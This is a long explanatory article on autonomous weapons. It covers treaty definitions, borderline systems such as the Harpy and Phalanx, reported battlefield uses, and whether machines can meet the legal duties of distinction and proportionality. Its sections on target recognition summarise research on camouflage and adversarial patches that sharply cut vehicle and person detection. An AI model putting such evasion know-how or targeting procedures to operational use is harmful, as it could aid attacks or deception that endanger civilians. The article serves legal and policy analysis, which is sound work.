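# Autonomous weapons and the ethical control of machine targeting decisions

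## What an autonomous weapon is and how it reaches a targeting decision

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening. Diplomats call it a "lethal autonomous weapons system" (LAWS), and campaigners call it a "killer robot". The weapon need not look like a robot or use artificial intelligence. Its operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, when or where, as Anews noted in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Since 1980, navies have had autonomous guns that fire at incoming missiles and aircraft, mostly in places with few civilians. Cheap image recognition now makes it possible to send a small drone after vehicles or fuel tanks in places where civilians live.

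States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts has worked on the subject since 2017, and in September 2026 it agreed on a non-binding text that sets out elements of a possible instrument.

Humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to these weapons, and almost every argument about them involves three of its duties. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets, spare civilians, and cancel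 or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. All three duties concern choices made during an attack, and with an autonomous weapon, people make some of those choices and software makes the rest.

### From the order to the strike

The Harpy is a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries. It is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area and then flies into its target. An air force that has to fly through a valley defended by radar-guided missiles could first use the Harpy to put the radars out of action.

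Most of the targeting happens before a weapon is launched. Aurel Sari (2026) describes the NATO procedure in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study from the University of Exeter. The alliance's governing council approves the kinds of target that planners may consider, and the commander gives guidance. Analysts find and describe candidates, staff check the quality and age of the intelligence, and reviewers validate each candidate by considering whether it is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. Targets that pass go onto a prioritised list. The crew that carries out the strike must still make a "positive identification", which means confirming that what they are about to attack is the target on the list.

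This doesn't work in the valley, because the radars are mobile and nobody knows where they are tonight. So the staff instead approve a description that covers any radar of certain types within a certain area. The weapon's version of that description is the target profile, the sensor pattern it treats as a target. A profile may be a shape, a heat signature or, for the Harpy, a library of known hostile radar emissions.

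The work then divides roughly as follows. Applied to the machine, "decides" means only that its computation settles the matter and no person checks.

| Step | What people decide | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Order | That air-defence radars are worth attacking and lawful to attack | Nothing |
| Target profile | Which emissions count as hostile | Nothing |
| Activation | Where and when to launch, and over what area | Nothing |
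| Search | Nothing further | Which signals to examine |
| Identification | Nothing further | Whether a signal matches the library |
| Selection | Nothing further | Which matching radar to attack, if there are several |
| Engagement | Nothing further, unless the design lets them call it off | When to commit, and the final approach |

People chose the class of target, and the machine chose a target within it. Sari concludes that identification and selection are never fully automatic, even in a weapon that everyone would call autonomous, because people do part of both when they choose the class. He defines identification as finding out what something is, and selection as committing to attack it in preference to something else. In a Harpy attack the two are nearly the same step, because a match with the library counts as approval to strike.

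The match checks much less than the validation review it replaces. It establishes that an emission resembles a stored one, but it cannot reveal whether the radar is parked beside a clinic. With image recognition, the human contribution to the targeting decision is also harder to inspect, because nobody writes the target profile out as a list. Engineers supply example pictures, and training sets the boundary between target and non-target.

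Sari thinks a weapon cannot realistically take over the upper rows of the table too for now. Headquarters have far more computing power, data and time than a drone, yet even they automate separate tasks rather than the whole chain.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and officials often sort weapons by the role a person plays in an attack. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human "on the loop", it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody approves the attack or is in a position to stop it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that these are not agreed legal categories. The actual degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how it is deployed and whether an operator can intervene before the strike.

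Targeting has many stages, and a person may be in the loop for some of them but not others. The officers in the valley example were in the loop when they approved the list of emissions, but not when the weapon picked a radar. A veto also depends on the operator having enough time and information to use it. An operator with two seconds to react, or with a jammed radio link, is on the loop according to the manual but out of it in practice. Sari notes that some targeting software leaves the operator with little to do except confirm. An operator who only confirms is still formally in the loop.

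### Three definitions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further action by its operator. A weapon that a supervisor can stop still counts as autonomous, since it can proceed if the supervisor does nothing. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on what the weapon is able to do and the second on its intended use, the two can overlap. A drone that is able to select and engage targets on its own, but that its makers meant only for targets an operator has picked, seems to meet both.

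The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as a guardian of the law of war, defines autonomous weapons more briefly as weapons systems that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. It says the weapon's sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares them with a target profile. The ICRC has at times interpreted "select" very broadly. In 2015 it defined the word as searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, which covers nearly every step before the strike.

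The experts' own version is paragraph 25 of their final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. It went through a long series of drafts. The draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, covered weapons with "functionally integrated technological components" that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no intervention by the person operating the system. Under that draft, a system still counts as autonomous if people determine only a set of potential targets or the characteristics of that set, but not if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

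Debate over the verb "identify" took up much of a session in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The dispute was about scope, because each function joined to the definition with "and" is another thing a weapon must do by itself to be covered. Sari finds at least five senses of "identify" in the group's records. The weakest is noticing that an object is there, which a ship's gun does. The strongest is a legal finding that the object is a military objective. Existing weapons make no such finding, so a definition that required one would cover almost nothing. A proposal of September 2025 would have limited the word to scanning and matching against a profile. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), kept the verb but not the explanation.

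The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a dispute over the word "specific" in the last week of talks. The chair had suggested excluding weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets", an idea that Panama and Colombia credited to the ICRC. Bangladesh argued that the chair's word order might let a weapon pick out individuals within a broad category. Ireland objected to the exclusion in either form, arguing that the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes.

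The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, answered by reading a set of understandings into the record shortly before the group adopted the paragraph. The source for them is an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered wording about purpose and primary function and had not adopted it. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of the definition by describing it as a guidance aid.

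He said a "specific group of targets" means a group that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class is different, because a system that works out which objects within it to identify, select and engage still meets the definition. For example, four launchers that a reconnaissance drone filmed behind a certain ridge are a specific group, while "any launcher of this type in the valley" is a category.

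Paragraph 25 also deals with the word "lethal". In the December 2025 draft, a weapon used only to damage objects or to injure was still a lethal autonomous weapon system, and the chair insisted that delegations read the provision on effects together with the paragraph's opening. A radar-hunting weapon is therefore not excluded just because its crew is aiming at equipment.

It is unclear how much weight the chair's reading carries. He called paragraph 25 a working characterisation, and when he invited comments, only Türkiye responded, stating for the record that the paragraph is descriptive and does not prejudge later understandings. The paragraph's two parts also fit together awkwardly, because a machine's capability stays the same from one mission to the next, while the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. On the plainest reading, a drone meets the definition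 when its crew sends it after any tank in a wood, but the same drone falls outside it when they mark one particular tank for it. The chair asked delegations to read the two parts consistently, but this does not settle how to classify the drone while it is in storage.

### Five borderline weapons

A landmine kills without anyone approving the explosion. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the news agency AFP, in a report Arab News ran as *‘A moral red line’?*, that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Sari argues that a mine typically doesn't select a target, because it merely reacts, without applying discriminating criteria or comparing candidates. Delegations have mostly left mines aside, partly because a separate CCW protocol already covers them. But the distinction between reacting and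 selecting is less sharp than it looks. A pressure plate that isn't triggered by anything lighter than a vehicle already sorts objects by one measured feature, and a target profile may be little more than a longer list of such features.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no operator input during the engagement. It therefore meets the US and ICRC definitions. On the chair's reading it also meets paragraph 25, because the crew sets the category of target and the gun selects which incoming missile to fire at. The United Kingdom, however, argued in 2018 that such a gun detects objects using parameters its controller specified but does not both detect and select on its own reasoning. That standard would also exclude the Harpy and practically everything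 else in service. States that want to exempt their ship defences have another route, because the December 2025 draft left room to exclude certain types of system later.

The radar-hunting Harpy is clearly an autonomous weapon under all three definitions. It chooses which radar to attack. The HARM, an American missile, also homes on radar emissions, but a crew fires it at a radar they have already identified, and the missile uses the emissions to improve its aim.

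A drone that keeps its lock on a target after losing its link to the pilot is harder to classify. A pilot watching the video marks one truck, software holds the truck in the frame, jamming cuts the connection, and the drone flies on and hits the truck. In US terms this is semi-autonomous, and paragraph 25 excludes it, because a person determined the specific target. Under the ICRC formula, too, a person selected the target. But if the truck drives under a bridge, three trucks come out the other side, and the software attacks whichever looks most like the one it lost, it is choosing within a class, and nobody can intervene. Sari makes the corresponding point that a homing missile begins to count as autonomous once the crew lets its seeker acquire any member of a target class within a search area. The crew may be able to make that change with a single setting.

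The last type is the decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who then decides. Israel uses one called Habsora, which reportedly cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data. Such software is not an autonomous weapon under any of the three definitions, because it applies no force and at least one person must act on its output before a strike. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives a simpler example, a vision system that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot respond to them. If an army removed the person and connected the output to a launcher, the software and launcher together would form an autonomous system, an arrangement that fits the June draft's phrase about integrated components well.

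### What is known about use

All three definitions depend on what a weapon's crew let it do in a given attack. Battlefield evidence seldom shows this and mostly concerns what the weapon could do.

In the best-known case, which is also one of the vaguest, forces in Libya reportedly used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition, against retreating fighters in March 2020. A UN panel of experts wrote a year later that the weapon had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. That phrase does not make clear whether an operator had marked the victims on a screen before any particular strike. Sari adds that the panel's account, even taken at face value, does not establish that the munition developed and validated its own targets.

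In 2025, Ukrainian officials claimed that two Russian drones could identify targets on their own. Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, in use near Sumy, identifies and selects targets by image recognition on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computing module. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* and iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* both carried the findings, but they relied on the same agency and so count as one source. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone* recounts a LinkedIn post in which a Ukrainian major general, Klochkov, made the claim about the MS001, an upgraded version of the Iranian-designed Shahed. He may well be right, but the post also complained about slow Ukrainian procurement, so he had a reason to stress the threat. A computing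 module in the wreckage shows that a drone had the means to run image recognition, but it is much weaker evidence of how the crew used it.

Ukraine's US-designed Hornet drone may also qualify as an autonomous weapon. It can apparently use artificial intelligence to pilot itself over Russian-held territory, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). However, the ICRC holds that software used only for navigation, not targeting, does not necessarily make a weapon autonomous. AFP wrote in its November 2026 report that analysts had noted the use of autonomous weapons by Russia in Ukraine and in US attacks in Iran, but that such weapons were not yet widespread.

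The fullest public account concerns 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarised a New York Times investigation of the attack, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. According to The Insider, operators directed the drone towards that particular petrol station, and on the final stretch the software selected a target by itself, reportedly after being trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to manoeuvre around a building and blew up nearby without reaching the tanks. This account is based on recovered wreckage and on how Ukrainian officers, drone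 experts and forensic specialists interpreted it.

"Fully autonomous" is an odd description of a weapon that people steered to a chosen address. If the target was the petrol station, personnel picked it and the software chose only the aiming point, so paragraph 25 excludes the drone for that attack. If the target was a propane tank, the crew supplied a place and a category and the machine was to choose within them, so the chair's reading includes the drone. The US distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on the same question. In either case, people chose to attack a petrol station. The failure that investigators describe was in steering around a building, and there is no sign that the software mistook something else for a propane tank.

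## Whether a machine can tell lawful targets from civilians

The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia reportedly carried software for recognising propane tanks, but identifying one does not establish whether it is a lawful target. Humanitarian law distinguishes military objectives from civilian objects, and people an attacker may target from people he may not. Appearance is only evidence of this legal status, and it is much better evidence for a warship than for a man in a field.

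### What distinction demands

The rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 contains the basic duty of distinction. Combatants are, broadly, members of a party's armed forces other than medics and chaplains. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a few similar groups. When a person's status is in doubt, the attacker must treat that person as a civilian.

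A person's conduct can override his status as a civilian or fighter. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, so a man laying a roadside bomb is a lawful target while he lays it. Under Article 41, a fighter gains protection when he is in enemy hands, when he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself. He loses that protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The attacker must spare anyone he recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as protected under Article 41.

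Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank normally qualifies by its nature, while a hotel qualifies only while troops are staying in it. In case of doubt, objects normally devoted to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are presumed to be in civilian use.

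Sensors measure some of this well and some of it hardly at all.

| Legal category | What a sensor can measure | What the measurement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Uniform, weapon, position among other soldiers | Whether he is a medic, or has stopped fighting |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Digging, carrying, running, firing | What the act is for, and which side it helps |
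| Surrendering or wounded fighter | Posture, body heat, a dropped weapon | Whether he means to stop, or is able to go on |
| Military objective by nature | Shape, heat, radar emission, engine noise | Whether it still works, and whose it is |
| Military objective by use | Shape, heat, movement | What it is carrying today, and for whom |

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for profit, he keeps his protection from attack. If he is stealing them for the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities. His movements might be exactly the same in both cases. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce such assessments to numerical values in a target profile.

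That conclusion is a little too strong as a general claim, because intentions do leave traces. A surveillance system could record that a truck picked up soldiers at a barracks an hour ago. But a small munition arriving over a road has only a few seconds of images, which don't include the truck's history. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) describes a bus that carried troops and then went back to carrying civilians before the strike, though the bus looks the same on both days.

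### One classifier in two places

Even when a sensor measures the right thing, the reliability of its output depends on where people use it. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 95% of everyone and everything else (its specificity). One army points it at a town of 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, and another points it at 100 vehicles on a front-line road, 80 of them military.

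| | People in the town | Vehicles on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Total present | 1,000 | 100 |
| Lawful targets present | 20 | 80 |
| Lawful targets flagged (95%) | 19 | 76 |
| Civilians or civilian vehicles flagged (5%) | 49 | 1 |
| Total flagged | 68 | 77 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 99% |

The classifier makes the same rate of errors in both places. In the town, though, there are 980 civilians for it to be wrong about, and 5% of 980 is more than twice the number of fighters present. If p is the proportion of lawful targets among everything the classifier examines, the share of correct flags is

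0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

At p = 5%, a flag is right exactly half the time.

The treaty's doubt rule gives no percentage at which doubt ends, but a person whom this classifier flags in the town is still far more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, so the flag alone cannot overcome the presumption of civilian status. To make 99% of its flags in the town correct while still catching 19 of the 20 fighters, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one civilian in 5,000, compared with one in 20 now.

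If a second sensor of the same quality examined the 68 flagged people, and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, it would confirm about 18 of the fighters and clear all but two or three of the civilians. Roughly 88% of the remaining flags would then be correct. But both sensors may make the same mistake, for example when someone carries a shovel over the shoulder. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a study of software for detecting drones, found that combining sensors helped only when their errors were independent, and could do harm when the errors were strongly correlated.

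Whether an attack is lawful therefore depends on the setting as well as the weapon. The law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which no normal use could make lawful, and also attacks that are indiscriminate in their circumstances. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to send an autonomous weapon after troop carriers if its user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. Using the same weapon might be lawful on a stretch of front that civilians left months ago.

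Despite the 99% figure, civilians on the road are no safer than civilians in the town. The system flags one of the 20 civilian vehicles on the road, which is 5%, and each civilian in the town runs the same 5% risk. The difference is that a larger proportion of strikes on the road hit something military.

### How recognition breaks

The example also assumes that the 95% figure holds in every setting. A detector's accuracy is measured on a particular set of test pictures, and it usually falls when the setting changes. Engineers call such a change domain shift. A network trained on examples learns whatever features separate the classes in those examples, including accidental ones such as the background or the light, and those features may be missing or misleading elsewhere.

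Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of widely used detectors on new military footage that no public model could have been trained on. The 3,316 frames came from sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The best detector approached 30% average precision, a score that rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. Additional training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results for views from the air but worsened them for views from the ground.

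These were public models without military training, so the result provides little evidence about the best classified system. The test was also easier than telling lawful targets from civilians, because the researchers merged tanks, army trucks, civilian cars and vans into a single class called "vehicle", and a detector got full credit for finding any of them. Finding an object is generally much easier than identifying its type. In *DroneShield-AI*, software that detected drones by their radio signals missed only 13 of 1,776 segments in which a drone was present, but it was right about 65% of the time when it had to sort drones into types.

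Other researchers have found the same weakness in aerial images. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) report in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* that new places, lighting, camera angles and vehicle types all reduce accuracy. Their method of adapting a detector to new surroundings raised a standard precision score by 4 to 23% over training on the original images alone, but it requires data from the new place. Heat cameras have this problem too. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports that infrared drone images differ substantially both within and between collections.

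Enemies also camouflage their vehicles to make them harder to recognize. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on photographs of vehicles under branches, nets, or multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide a vehicle from heat sensors as well as cameras. Performance fell substantially, even though most of the photographs were close-ups in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly. The team then used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. Average precision rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but by only 4.4 for multi-spectral covers, and that smaller gain required giving the software real examples of such covers to learn from. It is harder for an army to prepare a detector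 for camouflage it has not yet seen.

Adversarial patterns are a more precise form of interference. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can adjust a pattern step by step to minimize the detector's confidence that it has found an object, then print the result. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, did this to a detector of cars seen from above. When they pasted the pattern onto car roofs in digital images, average precision fell from 56.2% to 6.0%. A random pattern in the same place reduced it to 20.0%, so a good part of the drop came simply from covering the roof.

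The printed versions were less dependable. Woo and Lee put paper sheets about 1.2 metres long on real cars and filmed them from heights of 40 and 60 metres. The detector's average confidence dropped to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the location. They also attacked an older detector whose inner workings they knew completely, which an enemy usually would not. Such patterns can also hide people, at least in simulation. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a detector easily found figures dressed in random patches of colour but largely missed them once the researchers had optimised the patches.

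Most of these failures make a weapon miss something, and missing a tank does not violate the principle of distinction. All the vehicles in the camouflage tests were military, so confusing one with another threatens an army's own side more than it threatens civilians. Camouflage can still endanger civilians indirectly. A detector gives each object a score, and the weapon treats the object as a target if the score is above a threshold its designers chose. Camouflage lowers the scores of real targets. If an army responds by lowering the threshold, the weapon finds more of the hidden tanks but also mistakes more tractors for targets.

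Decoys produce false matches to a weapon's target profile. An inflatable tank in an empty field wastes a munition, but one beside a farmhouse may draw a strike onto the people inside. Camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses of war. Pretending to be a civilian or to surrender in order to kill or capture an enemy is perfidy, which the law forbids, but a target profile has to account for both lawful and unlawful deception.

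### Sharkey's objection and Schmitt's reply

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, has argued for many years that machines cannot meet the test of distinction. He says their sensors may detect a human being but cannot reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. He also points out that software needs a definition it can apply, and that the treaty defines a civilian only as someone who does not belong to certain other categories, which gives a programmer nothing to measure. Where the definition falls short, soldiers use common sense and their understanding of the situation, both of which he thinks machines lack.

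Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias among the risks of using sensor data to choose targets. In 2012, Human Rights Watch illustrated the problem with a mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier may understand that she is afraid and the children are playing, while a machine may detect two armed figures and a third person approaching fast.

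Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, replies that this shows at most that some uses are unlawful. He argues that a weapon that cannot distinguish lawful targets from civilians is not unlawful in itself if commanders can send it where there is nothing civilian to hit, such as against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. He and others add that machines should be compared with human soldiers, who are often tired, frightened or wrong. The law does not require perfection from soldiers, so on this view it should not require it from machines.

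The first part of the reply is sound because, as the arithmetic above shows, a classifier has no civilians to flag if there are none in the area. Militaries already use most autonomous weapons away from civilians. The ICRC wants a treaty to make this practice a rule by limiting such weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature and banning those that target people. It notes that an acoustic profile for a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well match the trucks of fleeing families.

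But this protects civilians only while armies keep these weapons in such places, and Sari expects that to change. Calling an area empty is also partly a prediction, since a road with no civilians at dawn may be full of them by noon if a nearby town comes under attack.

How machines compare with soldiers is harder to assess, because the recognition tests described above measured only machines. A comparison would need results for both on the same scenes. Soldiers and machines may also make different kinds of errors. A soldier's misjudgement is usually not shared by other soldiers, but every copy of a detector has the same weaknesses, so an enemy who discovers one can exploit it along the whole front.

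Sharkey's point about common sense is out of date in one respect, because language models that accept images can now describe a scene and give reasons for a judgement about it. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) had three small models released in 2025 classify drones from pictures, and each confused civilian with hostile drones at least once. Shown the same white quadcopter, one model classified it as a harmless civilian aircraft and another as hostile, citing its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards". Stronger models may do much better, but the second model's answer shows that a wrong judgement can come with a plausible reason, which makes the error harder for a person to notice.

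### A surrendering soldier

A soldier in a trench may try to surrender to an approaching drone by putting down his rifle. The ICRC defines surrender as a clear expression of the intention to stop fighting, made by raising hands, discarding weapons, showing a white flag or in "any other suitable fashion". Engineers could train a detector on the common gestures, such as raised hands, which are far easier to recognise than civilian status. The requirement that the expression be clear makes the task easier, because the law does not expect an attacker to guess at unexpressed intentions.

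The difficulty is the open-ended part of the definition. The ICRC points out that a man laying down a rifle and a man about to shoulder one may produce similar sensor readings. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded man may crawl towards the enemy line for help, and an unconscious one may look much like a rifleman lying prone.

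Schmitt's example of an empty desert does not solve this problem, because the law protects fighters who surrender even where there are no civilians. A weapon that targets only tanks could still encounter crews climbing out with their hands up.

Defenders of the weapons can argue that artillery is lawful even though a shell cannot recognise surrender either. The argument has some force, because Article 41 protects people whose surrender the attacker recognises or should recognise, and a gunner ten miles away often could not recognise it. But a drone that picks out individuals through a camera is close enough to receive the signal. If its software cannot interpret that signal, the surrender goes unrecognised because somebody chose to send such a weapon against people. The ICRC adds that using swarms of these weapons could amount to denial of quarter, the banned practice of fighting so that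 there are no survivors.

A cautiously designed weapon could hold fire whenever a person shows any recognised sign of surrender or injury. Some soldiers would fake these signs, but the weapon has no crew, so a false surrender would harm the attacker less than it would harm an infantry patrol. Holding fire would save many of those who use the familiar gestures, but a soldier who surrendered in some other way would depend on a person being able to intervene.

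### A farmer with a rifle

A man crossing a field with a rifle on his back may be a lookout for an armed group, or he may carry it to guard against wolves and thieves, as people do in many rural areas. Carrying a gun does not by itself amount to taking a direct part in hostilities.

Better sensors do not solve this problem. Suppose that in the town of 1,000 people, all 20 fighters and 60 of the civilians carry rifles. A perfect rifle detector would flag 80 people, of whom 20, or 25%, are fighters. That is worse than the imperfect classifier in the earlier example. The errors come from the target profile, which treats every armed person as a fighter.

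At first glance, a soldier might do no better than a machine at telling an armed farmer from a fighter, and soldiers have shot armed farmers. But a soldier may also know that it is lambing season, that the man waved yesterday, or that the village elder mentioned wolves. He can call out and see how the man responds. Designers could give a machine some of these abilities, especially the ability to watch someone for hours, but a munition with 20 minutes of fuel and a target profile for armed men has none of them.

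The doubt rule requires an attacker to treat a farmer carrying a rifle as a civilian unless there is better evidence than the rifle. A machine can follow this rule if its designers exclude armed men from its target profile. If they want it to attack fighters who look like farmers, it has to determine whom an armed man is working for, which no sensor measures.

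## Whether a machine can judge proportionality and take precautions

A weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter could still be used in an unlawful attack, because the duties of proportionality and precautions apply even when the target is a genuine military objective. Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on who is near the target and on the military advantage of destroying it at that moment, and neither can be determined from a match with a target profile, even a perfect one.

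### The reasonable commander

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm means deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or any combination of them. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if they expect excessive harm, and an attack already under way must stop if such harm becomes apparent.

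The words "expected" and "anticipated" tie the judgement to what the attacker could know when he decided. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher (2013) give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes 15. He has not broken the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected if he made reasonable use of the available information. Lawyers call this imagined person the reasonable commander.

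The treaty does not define "excessive". Schmitt and Thurnher say only that the law tolerates more civilian harm as the anticipated advantage grows, and they cite a commentary on the protocol that leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment". It is somewhat clearer which harms and advantages to compare. The ICRC counts indirect harm that the attacker could reasonably foresee, however late or far away it occurs, such as illness after a strike cuts the power to a water plant. The advantage has to be substantial and relatively close, not speculative.

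Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, refused to count the survival of the attacker's own forces as military advantage. This matters because one of the main reasons for using autonomous weapons is to keep crews out of danger.

### How armed forces estimate collateral damage

Collateral damage is the military term for incidental civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher describe an estimation procedure that takes account of the weapon's precision and blast, the attack tactics, the buildings near the target and the likelihood that civilians are inside them. In simplified form, the staff do the following:

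1. They work out the area in which the weapon could hurt people.
2. They find the buildings in that area and note what each is made of, because brick stops fragments that would pass through a tent.
3. They estimate how many civilians are likely to be there at the planned hour.
4. They check whether a smaller warhead, another angle of approach or another time would reduce the harm.
5. They estimate the remaining casualties. The higher the estimate, the more senior the officer who must approve the attack.

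Suppose a radar truck stands beside a country road, and the warhead is dangerous out to 50 metres. The only building within that distance is a store where two people work. If each has a 20% chance of death or serious injury, the estimate is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 casualties. If the weapon approached from the other side, most of the fragments would fly away from the store. If that halves the risk, the estimate falls to 0.2.

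This calculation doesn't include the radar's value. The estimate would be 0.2 whether the radar was about to guide missiles at a bomber or had broken down last week. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that programmers could get a machine to make such estimates, since the analysis uses objective data and scientific algorithms. But they regard the estimate as a policy tool for deciding who must approve an attack. The approving officer still has to weigh the harm against the advantage. When an attack hasn't been planned in advance, the pilot or ground commander often has to do this.

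Even estimating civilian harm would be harder for a munition in flight than for a headquarters. Headquarters staff can look up how many people usually work in a store, but there is no record of the people who happen to be walking past it.

### Why the comparison resists calculation

Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. A planner can count expected deaths and perhaps estimate how many more aircraft will get through if a radar is destroyed, but there is no agreed number of aircraft that justifies one death. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that the proportionality test requires more than balancing quantitative data, and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the human judgement involved. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, suggested that software could give schools a high weight in the damage calculation, but conceded that nobody had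 found a way to quantify the final weighing.

Human commanders have no such method either, and Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law requires only a reasonable judgement. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, goes further in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), denying that targeting decisions involve subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. That seems too strong for proportionality. Two careful commanders with the same information may reasonably disagree about whether ten deaths are excessive, which is why the "margin of judgment" exists.

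The advantage also changes with the campaign. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, a strike that destroys a command post and kills five civilians brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Likewise, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings more advantage than destroying the same tank far behind the front. Destroying the radar in the clearing may bring a large advantage before an air raid and almost none if headquarters cancels the raid, yet the radar's emissions are the same in both cases.

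For this reason, Sassòli says the system must constantly receive updated information on military advantage. This condition is demanding, since armies want autonomy partly because jamming cuts radio links, and the same jamming would stop the updates.

States also disagree about how much of a campaign to include when assessing the advantage of an attack. The ICRC lists eleven states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, that assess the advantage of an attack as a whole and not only of its separate parts. The ICRC accepts that a planner who sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a complex air attack may consider what each strike contributes to the whole. But the attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and unrelated strikes need separate assessments. Software that assessed advantage would therefore need information on which plan, if any, a strike on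 a particular radar was part of.

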